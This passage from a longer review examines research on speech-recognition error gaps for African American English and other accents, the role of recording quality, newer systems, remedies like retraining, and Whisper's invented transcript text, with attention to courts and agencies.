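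Jones's team nevertheless opposes interpreters for AAE. Jones told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that interpreters can undermine a speaker's credibility. The team would rather add the dialect to certification tests. Jones has also helped a company build a training course for transcribers. Training is a sensible response to an unfamiliar grammar, but the experiment did not test whether it works.

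### Humans and machines on the same recordings

A court short of reporters needs to know whether a speech recogniser would do worse than the person it replaces. Comparing the Philadelphia reporters' 82.9 per cent with a recogniser's score on different recordings cannot answer that question.

The reporters heard short, isolated sentences full of AAE features. Researchers often test recognisers on long interviews, where many sentences are easy but the speakers mumble, hesitate and interrupt each other. A recogniser that scored 80 per cent on interviews might therefore be better than the reporters or much worse.

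The scores may not measure the same thing. In the sentence about the neighborhood, the reporter got three of the six words right, which is 50 per cent accuracy. But the word error rate (WER) was 67 per cent, because WER also counts the word the reporter added. Subtracting a machine's WER from 100 and comparing the result with a human's accuracy can therefore make the machine look worse than a human whose transcript is identical.

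A fair comparison of human and AI transcription would give both the same recordings of Black English and Standard American English. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English and Standard American English*, tested human and AI services on both dialects, providing the control that the Philadelphia experiment lacked. Both kinds of service made more mistakes with Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally important ways. Replacing one kind of service with the other would therefore not by itself give Black speakers an equally accurate record. The choice between them depends on the size of each service's gap between dialects and on how many of its errors are consequential.

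Comparing transcribers on the same recordings can still be unfair, because someone has to decide what counts as correct. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts of African American English* (Heuser et al., 2024) compares six transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE, four made by people and two by speech recognisers. It examines how the transcripts differ in style, including how literally they record the speech and how they treat AAE grammar, and how those differences affect word error rate (WER).

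In the jail call, the suspect said "They done got it", and the police wrote "They got it". A recogniser that leaves out "done" is marked wrong only if the reference transcript includes the word. If the person who prepared the reference had also left it out, the recogniser would get a perfect score, and a court reporter who wrote exactly what the suspect said would be marked wrong.

Heuser and colleagues conclude that a speech recogniser's output depends on the decisions of the people who transcribed its training data. A model trained on transcripts that omit "done" will learn to leave the word out, so software that replaces human transcribers can repeat their habit of tidying dialect.

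## How large the machine error gap is and what causes it

Walker's tests showed that machine transcripts, like human ones, contain more mistakes when the speaker uses Black English. The best-known estimate of that difference comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who tested five commercial recognisers. Later researchers have reused that study's recordings, its way of matching speakers and its count of dialect features. They have also found a weakness in the recordings that makes it harder to say how much of the difference comes from dialect.

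### Five recognisers and 115 speakers

The Black speakers in the study came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews by linguists. They lived in Washington, D.C.; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina where nearly everyone is African American. The white speakers came from Voices of California, a similar collection, and lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County. Human experts had already transcribed both sets of interviews, so the researchers could score the machine transcripts against theirs.

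They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and left out recordings with a lot of background noise. They then made the spelling consistent, for example by changing "aks" to "ask", and deleted filler words and swear words, which some recognisers leave out on purpose.

A speaker's age and gender also affect how well recognisers perform, so the researchers used propensity-score matching to make the two groups comparable. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker, given only the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. They then paired snippets from the two groups with nearly equal estimates. This left 2,141 snippets from each group, totalling 19.8 hours of speech from 73 Black and 42 white speakers.

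The recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had an average word error rate (WER) of 35 errors per hundred words for the Black speakers and 19 for the white speakers. Every company's error rate was nearly twice as high for Black speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate overall, with 27 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 15 for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45 and 23, so even Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was higher than Apple's for white speakers.

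The averages don't show how many transcripts were nearly worthless. Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five systems' error rates for each snippet, and the result exceeded one error for every two words in 23 per cent of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6 per cent of white speakers'. Black men had the highest average WER, at 41 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Black women and 21 per cent for white men.

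### Whether the words or the sounds were harder

Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know whether the recognisers' language models or their acoustic models were failing. They couldn't inspect the inner workings of the commercial systems, so they looked for differences in the speech itself.

Words missing from the recognisers' vocabularies could not explain the gap between Black and white speakers. The researchers compiled each system's vocabulary from all the words in its transcripts. Google's included at least 98.7 per cent of the words Black speakers said and 98.6 per cent of those white speakers said.

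Another possibility was that the language models found Black speakers' sentences less likely. They checked this by measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. For a snippet of N words, w₁ to w_N, it is

perplexity = exp( −[log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + … + log P(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)] / (N − 1) )

Each P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, given all the words before it. If every P were 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the words better. GPT-2, standing in for the companies' own models, had an average perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' snippets and 55 on the white speakers'. Two other public models ranked the groups the same way. The Black speakers' snippets were easier to predict partly because those speakers used fewer different words. If the language models were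 causing the error gap, perplexity should have been higher on the Black speakers' snippets.

The last test used 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Microsoft's system had a WER of 13 per cent for the Black speakers and 7 per cent for the white speakers. Apple's figures were 28 and 12, and Google's were 17 and 11. Averaged over the five systems, the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers. Because the wording was identical, the difference had to come from the sound, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models performed poorly on the pronunciation and rhythm of African American English (AAE).

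The phrase test is good evidence about vocabulary but weaker evidence about grammar. It included a phrase only if a white Californian had also said it, so very few of the phrases can have contained a habitual "be" or a missing "is". The recordings may also have differed in quality. A bad microphone can cause errors in an acoustic model just as an unfamiliar accent can, and the test can't separate the two causes.

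### The Princeville cassettes

Koenecke and colleagues offered one more piece of evidence that dialect was responsible. A linguist listened to 150 of the Black speakers' snippets and counted the features of AAE in each, then divided by the number of words to get a dialect density. "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five features in thirteen words, among them "done" and the missing final consonant of "at", so its density is 0.38. The researchers could then compare density with error from place to place:

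| Place | Recording | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | cassette, 2004 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington | digital, 2016 | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester | digital, 2016 | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento | digital, 2014 | not measured | 18% |
| Humboldt County | digital, 2017 | not measured | 15% |

Transcription errors rise with dialect density, as expected if dialect causes them. But the place with the highest dialect density is also the only one where the interviewers recorded on cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the tape and thought it unlikely to affect their main results.

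Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, were less sure. They ran Whisper on a later and larger release of CORAAL, with 231 interviews in seven sets. On the full interviews, its WER was highest for the three sets with the weakest recordings. It was 33 per cent for Princeville, 27 per cent for the Lower East Side of New York, where interviewees had no microphone of their own, and 22 per cent for a set of old tapes from Washington. Atlanta's recordings were digital, but their WER was still 21 per cent.

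When Li and colleagues fed Whisper the Princeville interviews one utterance at a time, its WER was 56 per cent, about double its rate for two sites in Georgia. They also tested it on a documentary film, *This Side of the River*, in which a professional crew with better equipment interviewed Princeville residents about everyday matters. On 316 utterances by African American residents in the film, Whisper's WER was 29 per cent, about half its rate on the other Princeville interviews.

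Equipment may not account for all of that difference. The film's speakers and sentences differed from the corpus's, people may speak more carefully in front of a film crew, and editors tend to choose clips that an audience can follow. Li and colleagues also found that small language models trained on the other sites generally predicted Princeville's transcripts worse than any other site's, so the wording there differs as well as the recordings. Because the study included no white speakers, it can't show how large the racial gap would be if everyone had the same microphone.

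The objection weakens the link between dialect density and error. Princeville differs from the other two places in both dialect density and the use of tape, so a correlation that pools all three will attribute some of the errors caused by tape to dialect. But tape cannot explain the difference between Rochester and Washington, because interviewers recorded both digitally in 2016. Washington's dialect density was nearly twice Rochester's, and its median WER was 31 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in Rochester. Washington's median was also far above those for the two Californian sites, so cassettes cannot have produced the whole gap.

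But "digital" is a loose category that covers good and bad microphones in quiet and noisy rooms. The human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16 per cent of the CORAAL snippets and 11 per cent of the Californian ones, which suggests the CORAAL audio was slightly harder to hear. Koenecke and colleagues got nearly identical results when they removed these snippets.

### Comparisons with the same microphones

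Testing other recognisers does not answer Li and colleagues' objection if the recordings still differ. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) tested four models that had learned from large amounts of mostly untranscribed speech. All four had higher error rates on CORAAL than on interviews with white speakers, at 28 per cent against 21 for the best model and 53 against 37 for the model with the widest gap. But the white speakers were recorded in a sound-attenuated booth. One automatic measure rated their audio 3.0 out of 5 and the Black speakers' 2.3, although another found a smaller difference. The study therefore shows that the gap recurs in a newer kind of model, but it provides weaker evidence about the cause than the original study did.

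Two other studies kept the recording conditions much more alike. For *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) recorded nurses' home visits in New York City. Every patient wore the same type of clip-on wireless microphone, which recorded on a separate channel from the nurse's. The researchers chose ten long recordings with little background noise, five with Black patients and five with white patients. Two research assistants transcribed them by hand, because outside transcription services had a WER of 14 per cent. All four recognisers, including Whisper and two from Amazon, were less accurate for the Black patients. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* gives the median WER for Amazon's general system as 50 per cent for Black patients and 33 per cent for white patients.

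That gap is about as large as the original one, and unequal equipment can't easily explain it. But the 860 utterances come from only ten people, so one or two patients with weak voices could have changed the result considerably. The results from the four recognisers also aren't independent, because all four processed the same ten voices.

The other study took its speakers from a single region, which also deals with the complaint that Koenecke and colleagues compared easterners with Californians. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, used recordings of sixteen long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest, two men and two women from each of four ethnic groups. They all read lists of words in the same frame, "write ___ today", under the same recording conditions. The researchers ran the recordings through four commercial systems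 in 2022 and got these error rates:

| System | African American | White | ChicanX (Mexican American) | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

Because everyone read the same words, differences in vocabulary or grammar could not have caused the gap. The design resembles the matched-phrase test but also holds recording conditions constant, and the African American speakers still had a third more errors than the white speakers. The gap is smaller than in the interviews, probably because people pronounce words more carefully when they read a list and the fixed frame excludes dialect grammar. With four people per group, the figures for individual systems may partly reflect who took part. IBM's system showed no gap between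 Black and white speakers but did very badly with the ChicanX group. That group had the highest average error of the four, so unequal error is not confined to AAE.

Recording conditions also complicate studies of other languages. YouTube has one automatic caption setting for Spanish, regardless of the speaker's country. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, uploaded recordings of 278 speakers from seven countries and compared the captions with human transcripts. The word error rate was 16 per cent for Puerto Rico, 18 for Mexico, between 20 and 22 for Chile, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela, and 24 for Argentina.

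The two lowest figures, for Puerto Rico and Mexico, are the least comparable with the rest. Puerto Rico's comes from only five speakers, all women, and Mexico's from TEDx talks, while most of the other speakers read from a script. In a statistical model that used country alone, Puerto Rico and Peru had significantly lower error than Mexico. Once Jimenez and Kern added the loudness of each sentence, no country differed significantly from Mexico.

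This does not show that dialect made no difference. Loudness depends partly on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, but speakers of some dialects may also talk more softly than others. If they do, a model that adjusts for loudness removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The same risk applies to AAE. Adjusting for audio quality afterwards is a poor substitute for recording everyone with the same microphone in the same room.

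### Which features of AAE cause errors

Comparing groups shows that a gap exists, but not which sounds or sentences produce it. To identify those, researchers compare speech that contains a particular dialect feature with speech that lacks it.

*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) compares reduced and full pronunciations within one set of CORAAL interviews, recorded in Washington in 1968 and 1969, so differences between the sites' equipment could not affect the result. The reduced pronunciations were words with shortened final consonants, such as "tes'" for "test", and words ending in "-in'" instead of "-ing". The recogniser wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate two to four percentage points higher on these than on full pronunciations. One likely reason is that a shortened word sounds like more other words. "Tes'" differs by one sound from 21 other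 words, including "guess" and "ten".

If so, a language model should help, because "guess" seldom fits a sentence about a test. When Mojarad and Tang added one, such near neighbours fell from 7.9 to 3.3 per cent of all errors on the words they studied. That probably overstates the benefit, because they had trained the language model partly on transcripts of the same interviews. Even with the language model, the recogniser did about three points worse on the reduced forms.

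Mojarad and Tang later made a much larger comparison, of 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between two pauses) by 223 speakers from eight sets of CORAAL interviews. They examined consonant reduction again, and also the null copula, as in "She happy". They separated the utterances in which only one of the two features could occur from those in which both could. The five recognisers were two of the older kind with a separate language model, two sizes of wav2vec 2.0 and the smallest English version of Whisper.

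The null copula increased errors more than consonant reduction did. Utterances without the verb had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances with it, depending on the recogniser. Consonant reduction mainly affected recognition of the word it occurred in. The odds that a recogniser would get that word exactly right were 1.2 to 2.2 times higher when the speaker pronounced it in full. The effect on the WER of the whole utterance was at most three points, and in four of the five systems it disappeared when the analysis counted each utterance only once. Larger versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but neither effect consistently shrank.

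Mojarad and Tang found no sign that the two features compound. They had suspected it because a recogniser that has lost one word has less context for recovering the next, but when both features occurred together, the damage was close to the sum of their separate effects. The estimates are imprecise, and the true combined effect could be anywhere from about eight points less than the sum to four points more. One of their thirty tests suggested compounding, but with that many tests, one or two would do so by chance.

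Some of these errors may come from the scoring. The CORAAL transcribers used standard spelling for pronunciation but wrote down grammar as they heard it. If a speaker says "tes'" and the recogniser writes "tes", the output matches the sound but counts as an error because the reference has "test". Adding an "is" that the speaker left out (the null copula) also counts as an error. In an eight-word utterance, one added "is" raises the WER by 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the effect that Mojarad and Tang measured. They did not check what the recognisers wrote where the verb was missing, so some of the errors may have been harmless.

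In all five systems, a null copula (a missing form of "be") made the recogniser less likely to correctly transcribe another word in the same utterance that ended in two consonants. If the effect is real, the errors went beyond the missing verb. Chang and colleagues found that recognisers also standardised other parts of the grammar. Across four models, recognisers added an "-s" ending that the reference transcript lacked 1,268 times in the CORAAL speech, against 711 times in the white speakers' speech.

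The larger study lacks the main strength of the earlier one because its recordings range from 1960s tapes to recent digital files. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that utterances with and without a null copula came from different mixtures of places and equipment, and that they did not correct for this in their statistical models. Older recordings may therefore account for part of the ten-point effect.

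Their measure of consonant reduction has a different weakness. Software labelled each final consonant as present or absent, and on a sample of 2,714 words its labels matched one human annotator's 64 per cent of the time and another's only 41 per cent. The two annotators agreed with each other 60 per cent of the time. Mislabelled words would tend to make the effect of reduction look smaller than it is.

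### How much the known features explain

The null copula can ruin a sentence, but it is too rare to explain most of the difference between the groups, so the finding about it is compatible with that of Koenecke and colleagues, who blamed sound and not grammar. The 150 snippets that their linguist coded averaged 47 words, with 3.5 features of pronunciation and only half a feature of grammar. A gap of 16 errors per hundred words amounts to about 7.5 extra errors per snippet. Even if every grammatical feature caused three extra errors, grammar would account for 1.5 of them, or a fifth of the gap.

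By the same rough arithmetic, each pronunciation feature would have to cause nearly two extra errors to account for the rest of the gap. Consonant reduction seems unlikely to cause that many, because it mostly harms a single word and often none. The features that linguists usually count therefore probably leave much of the gap unexplained. Other research also suggests this. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which a list of pronunciation features accounted for 20 per cent of a Microsoft recogniser's errors across several ethnic varieties of American English. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Dutch and Mandarin in which pronunciation differences explained only a fraction of the unequal error.

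Scott and colleagues make a stronger claim, that particular vowels are a main cause of the errors for African American speakers. Some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, and recognisers trained on people who pronounce them the same may write "cot" for both. Others pronounce "pen" like "pin". The mechanism is plausible, and "caught" was transcribed as "cot", but by the researchers' own counts it can directly explain only a handful of the extra errors. Apple's system made 1,854 errors for the African American speakers and 1,218 for the white speakers, a difference of 636. Ten of the errors for African American speakers coincided with one of the two vowel features, compared with six for white speakers.

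It is fairly well established that the recognisers in these studies did worse with Black speakers partly because of how the speech sounded, and that poor recordings added to the measured gap. Nobody yet knows how much of the rest comes from consonants, vowels, rhythm or speed, or how many of the original 16 points would remain if all 115 speakers had used the same equipment. A court or clinic also can't assume that the 16-point figure applies to its own recordings, because the gap varied widely with the system and the kind of speech. IBM's system showed no gap on the word lists, while Apple's showed a gap of 22 points on the interviews.

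Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the underlying cause of the gap was too little Black speech in the training data. They did not test this, which would have required changing the data and seeing whether the gap changed. Chang and colleagues describe an attempt to do so, in which researchers used software to find African American English in a large body of recordings and added it to the training data with machine-made transcripts. This cut the gap by 38.5 per cent, so missing data is probably part of the cause. But balanced data may not be enough. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed unequally.

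Extra training can also make a model less accurate on recordings from outside the training collection. Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, and its average WER on interviews from that collection fell from 34 to 27 per cent. On the film about Princeville, its WER rose from 29 to 82 per cent. The model had presumably picked up patterns peculiar to the CORAAL recordings or their transcripts, so a developer whose recogniser improves on CORAAL still has to show that it does better with other speakers of the dialect.

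## Whether newer speech recognisers have closed the gap

The best-known figures for the gap in transcription error between Black and white speakers date from 2020, and recognisers have become much more accurate since then. A court that expects better engineering to solve the problem needs to know whether the gap has also shrunk. Finding out requires testing old and new systems on the same speech, because the recordings used in a newer study may be easier to transcribe.

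### Sixteen recognisers on the same recordings

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between October 2021 and November 2025, including three versions of Whisper, Google's Chirp 3 and several models from Meta. They used eight datasets of accented English that the recognisers' developers had not used in their own evaluations.

For each dataset, the researchers measured the gap in word error rate (WER) between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent, which was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in the other. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

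To test whether newer systems had smaller gaps, they calculated the rank correlation between release date and gap size. It is −1 if every release had a smaller gap than the one before, and 0 if gaps tended neither to shrink nor to grow with later releases. The correlation was significantly negative in only two datasets, at −0.75 for speakers from Britain and Ireland and −0.60 for sentences read aloud by second-language speakers.

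Even those two results are not very encouraging. The gap for Irish speakers grew again over the last few releases, and with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, it was back at the four-year average of about 9 points. On the read sentences, the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers still made 10 more errors per hundred words for them than for Americans.

The gaps on the other six datasets may still have narrowed. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to count as significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. But the gaps moved erratically from one release to the next. On one set of short sentences, the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS, released in 2023, than with a 2022 version of Whisper. Meta had built MMS to cover many more languages, so a loss of accuracy in English is not surprising,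 but the loss for American speakers was far smaller.

More specialised systems also did worse. NVIDIA's Canary, which leads a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5 per cent, did up to 10 points worse with Nkore speakers than older versions of Whisper. When one speaker said "draw me a sheep", which Whisper had transcribed correctly in 2022, Canary produced "turn me a say". A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer recogniser, or one with a better average, will have a smaller gap.

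### What developers test

Metzger and colleagues blame the benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare their models. Of the 61 evaluations they counted in the developers' own technical reports, only 12 used a test set that took accent into account, and none of those 12 were in Meta's reports on MMS and Omnilingual. Mainstream US English was always represented, often in several settings. A developer would quickly notice if a new model did worse with American speakers, but could release one that did much worse with Nkore speakers without finding out.

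The pattern of setbacks fits this explanation. Whenever a later system did worse than an earlier one, the researchers recorded the increase in WER, and they averaged these increases for each accent. The average was higher for the worst-served accent than for the standard one in all eight datasets, and the difference was significant in six. On one set of sentences, the average increase was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for Americans.

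Some of that difference is probably arithmetic, however. If a change raises every error rate by half, a group at 4 per cent rises to 6 and a group at 30 per cent rises to 45. A lack of accent testing also can't be the whole explanation, because three of the nine test sets in NVIDIA's report on Canary did consider accent, and Canary still lost ground with Nkore speakers. Developers who tested more accents would at least learn of such losses, but they would still have to act on the results.

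### How far the result reaches

None of the eight datasets includes African American English (AAE). Seven consist mainly of recordings of people who speak English as a second language, and most of the speech is read aloud, often by university students. The findings are therefore more relevant to an immigrant's asylum interview than to the testimony of a Black Philadelphian who speaks AAE. Real interviews are also harder to transcribe than speech read aloud.

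Choosing the worst-served accent also makes the gap larger than it would be for most speakers. The groups are small, too. One collection has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five each, so one or two unclear voices could make an accent look like the hardest to transcribe. In the only dataset of unscripted speech, the American comparison is a single recording that one of the researchers made.

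Treating 16 models from different laboratories as one series is also a problem because some were research models meant to cover a thousand languages, which a court would never have bought for English. The best system available each year would be a better guide to what courts actually choose.

Mojarad and Tang compared smaller and larger versions of the same recogniser on African American English, which avoided comparisons across laboratories. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate (WER) of 42 per cent, compared with 48 for the smaller one. But when a speaker left out "is" or "are", the WER rose by 13.0 points for the large version and 11.1 for the smaller one. Kaldi, an older type of recogniser, showed the same pattern when its developers trained it on ten times as much data. Its overall WER fell by a point, while the effect of the missing verb rose from 9.7 points to 13.6.

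The margins of error overlap, so the better versions may not have handled the missing verb worse, but they didn't handle it clearly better. Results for reduced consonants were mixed. Shortening a word hurt recognition of that word less in the large version of wav2vec 2.0 than in the small one, but its effect on the error rate of the whole utterance was no smaller. These systems are all old or small, so the results give reason to doubt that size alone will remove the gap, but they don't show how well today's largest recognisers handle AAE.

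### Recent commercial systems

Some newer tests do cover products that companies currently sell. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaSpeechBench*, collected ten hours of mostly spontaneous speech from YouTube for each of six English accents and had people transcribe it. Several well-known systems had these word error rates:

| System | Chinese | Indian | Japanese | Filipino | Scottish | Singaporean |
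|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large v3 (2023) | 17% | 8% | 18% | 14% | 27% | 14% |
| Microsoft Azure | 17% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 28% | 14% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 17% | 8% | 19% | 12% | 31% | 17% |
| Google Gemini 3.0 Flash | 21% | 8% | 30% | 16% | 34% | 16% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 19% | 12% | 26% | 20% | 36% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 66% | 17% | 39% | 38% | 44% | 36% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 13% | 7% | 16% | 12% | 24% | 12% |

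Whisper large v3 is three years old, yet it made fewer errors on every accent than Gemini 3.0 Flash, Scribe v2 or OpenAI's own newer GPT-4o Transcribe. Alibaba's model did better than Whisper on all six, but its WER for Scottish speakers was still more than three times its rate for Indian speakers. (Several of the researchers work for Alibaba.)

The benchmark has no American or southern British group, so it can't measure the gap in errors between these accents and a standard one. The six groups also appear in different videos, so sound quality may explain some of the differences between them. The table does show that an agency that chooses a system by reputation could get one that makes two or three times as many errors as another on the same speech.

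Recently published studies may test older systems. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that six commercial services made 6 to 10 more errors per hundred words for people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, than for a comparison group. The paper appeared at a conference in June 2026, but the researchers had collected the transcripts in October 2023. Google has since replaced the model they tested.

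Some of the newest products answer speech directly, without a separate recogniser that first produces a transcript. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, tested two of them, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. Each model heard 120 sentences in 24 voices and four speaking styles, and answered a comprehension question about each sentence. The percentage of correct answers depended on the accent:

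| Accent of the voice | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Both models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers to the Mandarin-accented voices as to the General American ones. A Google program synthesised all the voices, so they spoke the same words with no difference in microphones or rooms. This removes the main objection to the comparisons between interview collections.

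But none of the synthetic voices spoke AAE, and one program's imitation of an accent may exaggerate it or leave out features that real speakers have. The researchers also regenerated any clip that a transcription check got more than 5 per cent wrong, which may have removed some of the hardest speech and narrowed the gap. They found that, for models they could inspect, accuracy differences in the synthetic voices broadly predicted those in real recordings, but they did not repeat the question-answering test with real people.

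If an agency used such a model to assess an interview, a reviewer would have even less to check than with a transcript, where the wrong word is at least visible. An incorrect answer doesn't show which word the model got wrong.

### Retraining and erasing accents

*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) reports the Google experiment that Chang and colleagues described, which narrowed the gap by adding AAE to the training data. The researchers had only about 20 hours of transcribed interviews in AAE, and those were unlike the short voice searches that their recogniser handled. So they used the interviews and some YouTube speech to train a classifier to detect AAE. They then used the classifier and rough location data to pick out more than eight million untranscribed voice searches. A larger recogniser transcribed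 these, and the researchers trained the smaller one on these transcripts.

The word error rate for African American English (AAE) fell from 6.5 per cent to 6.0, while the rate for other speakers stayed at 5.2, so the gap narrowed from 1.3 points to 0.8. On a second test set, from the 70 largest American metropolitan areas, the gap narrowed only from 2.3 points to 2.0. The classifier had also selected the test recordings, so the improvement may not extend to AAE speakers it failed to identify.

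Training only on searches from the South cut the gap further, to 0.6 points. But the WER for other speakers rose from 5.2 to 5.5 per cent, so nearly half the reduction came from making the recogniser worse for them. An agency that looked only at the gap would rate this version best, even though the version trained on all the data gave AAE speakers slightly more accurate transcripts.

Another idea is to remove information about accent from inside the recogniser, so that it can't treat speakers differently. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) tried this on the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0. A recogniser represents each stretch of sound as a list of numbers. Parekh found the combinations of these numbers that best distinguished seven accents, and halved their strength.

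After accents were erased, the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents rose slightly, from 21.3 points to 21.7. Word error rate increased by 0.7 points for Welsh speakers and 0.6 for Malaysian speakers, while the rate for Americans barely changed. The recogniser probably needs much of the accent information to tell words apart. For example, the sound of a vowel can reveal where a speaker comes from, but it also helps distinguish "pen" from "pin". The changes are too small, and the test of 700 clips on one old model too limited, to show that erasing accents generally widens the gap, but the experiment does show that a remedy that sounds fair may not help.

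Shamsaie and Modarressi had more success by keeping the accent information but separating it from information about the words. They added a small network to WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, and trained it to do this using equal amounts of speech from each synthetic voice. On real recordings of accented English, the WER for the worst-served group fell from 28.7 per cent to 23.5, and for the best-served from 16.1 to 14.9. Every group improved and the gap narrowed by a third, from 12.6 points to 8.6, though the worst-served group's error rate was still over 50 per cent higher than that of the best-served. WavLM dates from 2021, so newer recognisers may benefit less.

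### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers that generate text can also write words when nobody is speaking, an error that older recognisers seldom made. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains how this happens in Whisper. The decoder selects each piece of text based on the audio and the text so far. When the audio contains only room noise, it gives little guidance, and the decoder continues with text that was common in its training. The decoder has no way to write "silence" and can only stop, which it doesn't do reliably. Each invented word then makes a plausible next word more likely.

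In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents passages when transcribing ordinary conversation. They took 13,140 segments, averaging ten seconds, from interviews with people with aphasia and a comparison group without it, and ran them through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented passages usually differed between runs, while the transcription of real speech changed little. The researchers therefore looked for segments where the two transcripts disagreed and had more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

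The researchers found invented passages in 1.4 per cent of the transcripts. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then invented several more sentences, one containing the words "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people". The researchers judged 38 per cent of the invented passages harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or a website. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any passage that Whisper invented identically both times.

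Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* points out that if a recogniser invents text in 1 per cent of segments, an interview of 100 segments has only a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no invented text. This assumes that inventions occur independently. If they cluster in bad recordings, more interviews will contain none and others will contain several.

Invented text appeared in 1.7 per cent of transcribed segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the comparison group. At those rates, about 18 per cent of 100-segment interviews with speakers with aphasia would contain none, against 30 per cent for the comparison group. The difference remained when Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups on age, gender, race and education.

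The researchers suspected that pauses caused the invented text. On average, 41 per cent of a recording from someone with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15 per cent for the comparison group. Segments with longer pauses were also more likely to contain invented text. But pauses probably don't explain everything, because within each group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the rest. Among speakers with aphasia, the figures were 42 and 41 per cent.

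The researchers suggested, but did not test, that other people who pause a lot may face the same risk, including some very old people and people speaking a second language. They also could not tell whether Whisper invents more text for Black speakers, because only 27 of the 437 participants were African American. It is therefore fairly well established that Whisper invents more text for people with aphasia, but no such difference has been established for dialect.

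A speaker who switches languages can also trigger invented text. *A Validation Framework for Automated Transcription in Social Science*, an audit of parole and pardon hearings in Connecticut and Louisiana, presented its first results to sociologists in August 2026. The researchers ran a small version of Whisper on 87 segments from one Connecticut pardon hearing, and the transcripts of four segments contained invented text. In one of these, an applicant addressed the board in Spanish, and the transcript repeated a single English sentence dozens of times.

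This example comes from one hearing and one of Whisper's weaker versions, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. Unlike a fluent invention, the same sentence repeated dozens of times would be obvious to a reader. But recovering what the applicant told the board would still require the recording and someone who knows Spanish.

### How often current systems invent text

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 problem segments in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of them, probably because of an update the month before. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia. Services from five rival companies produced no comparable inventions on the same segments, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favoured the rivals, because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed, and other recognisers might fail on different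 ones.

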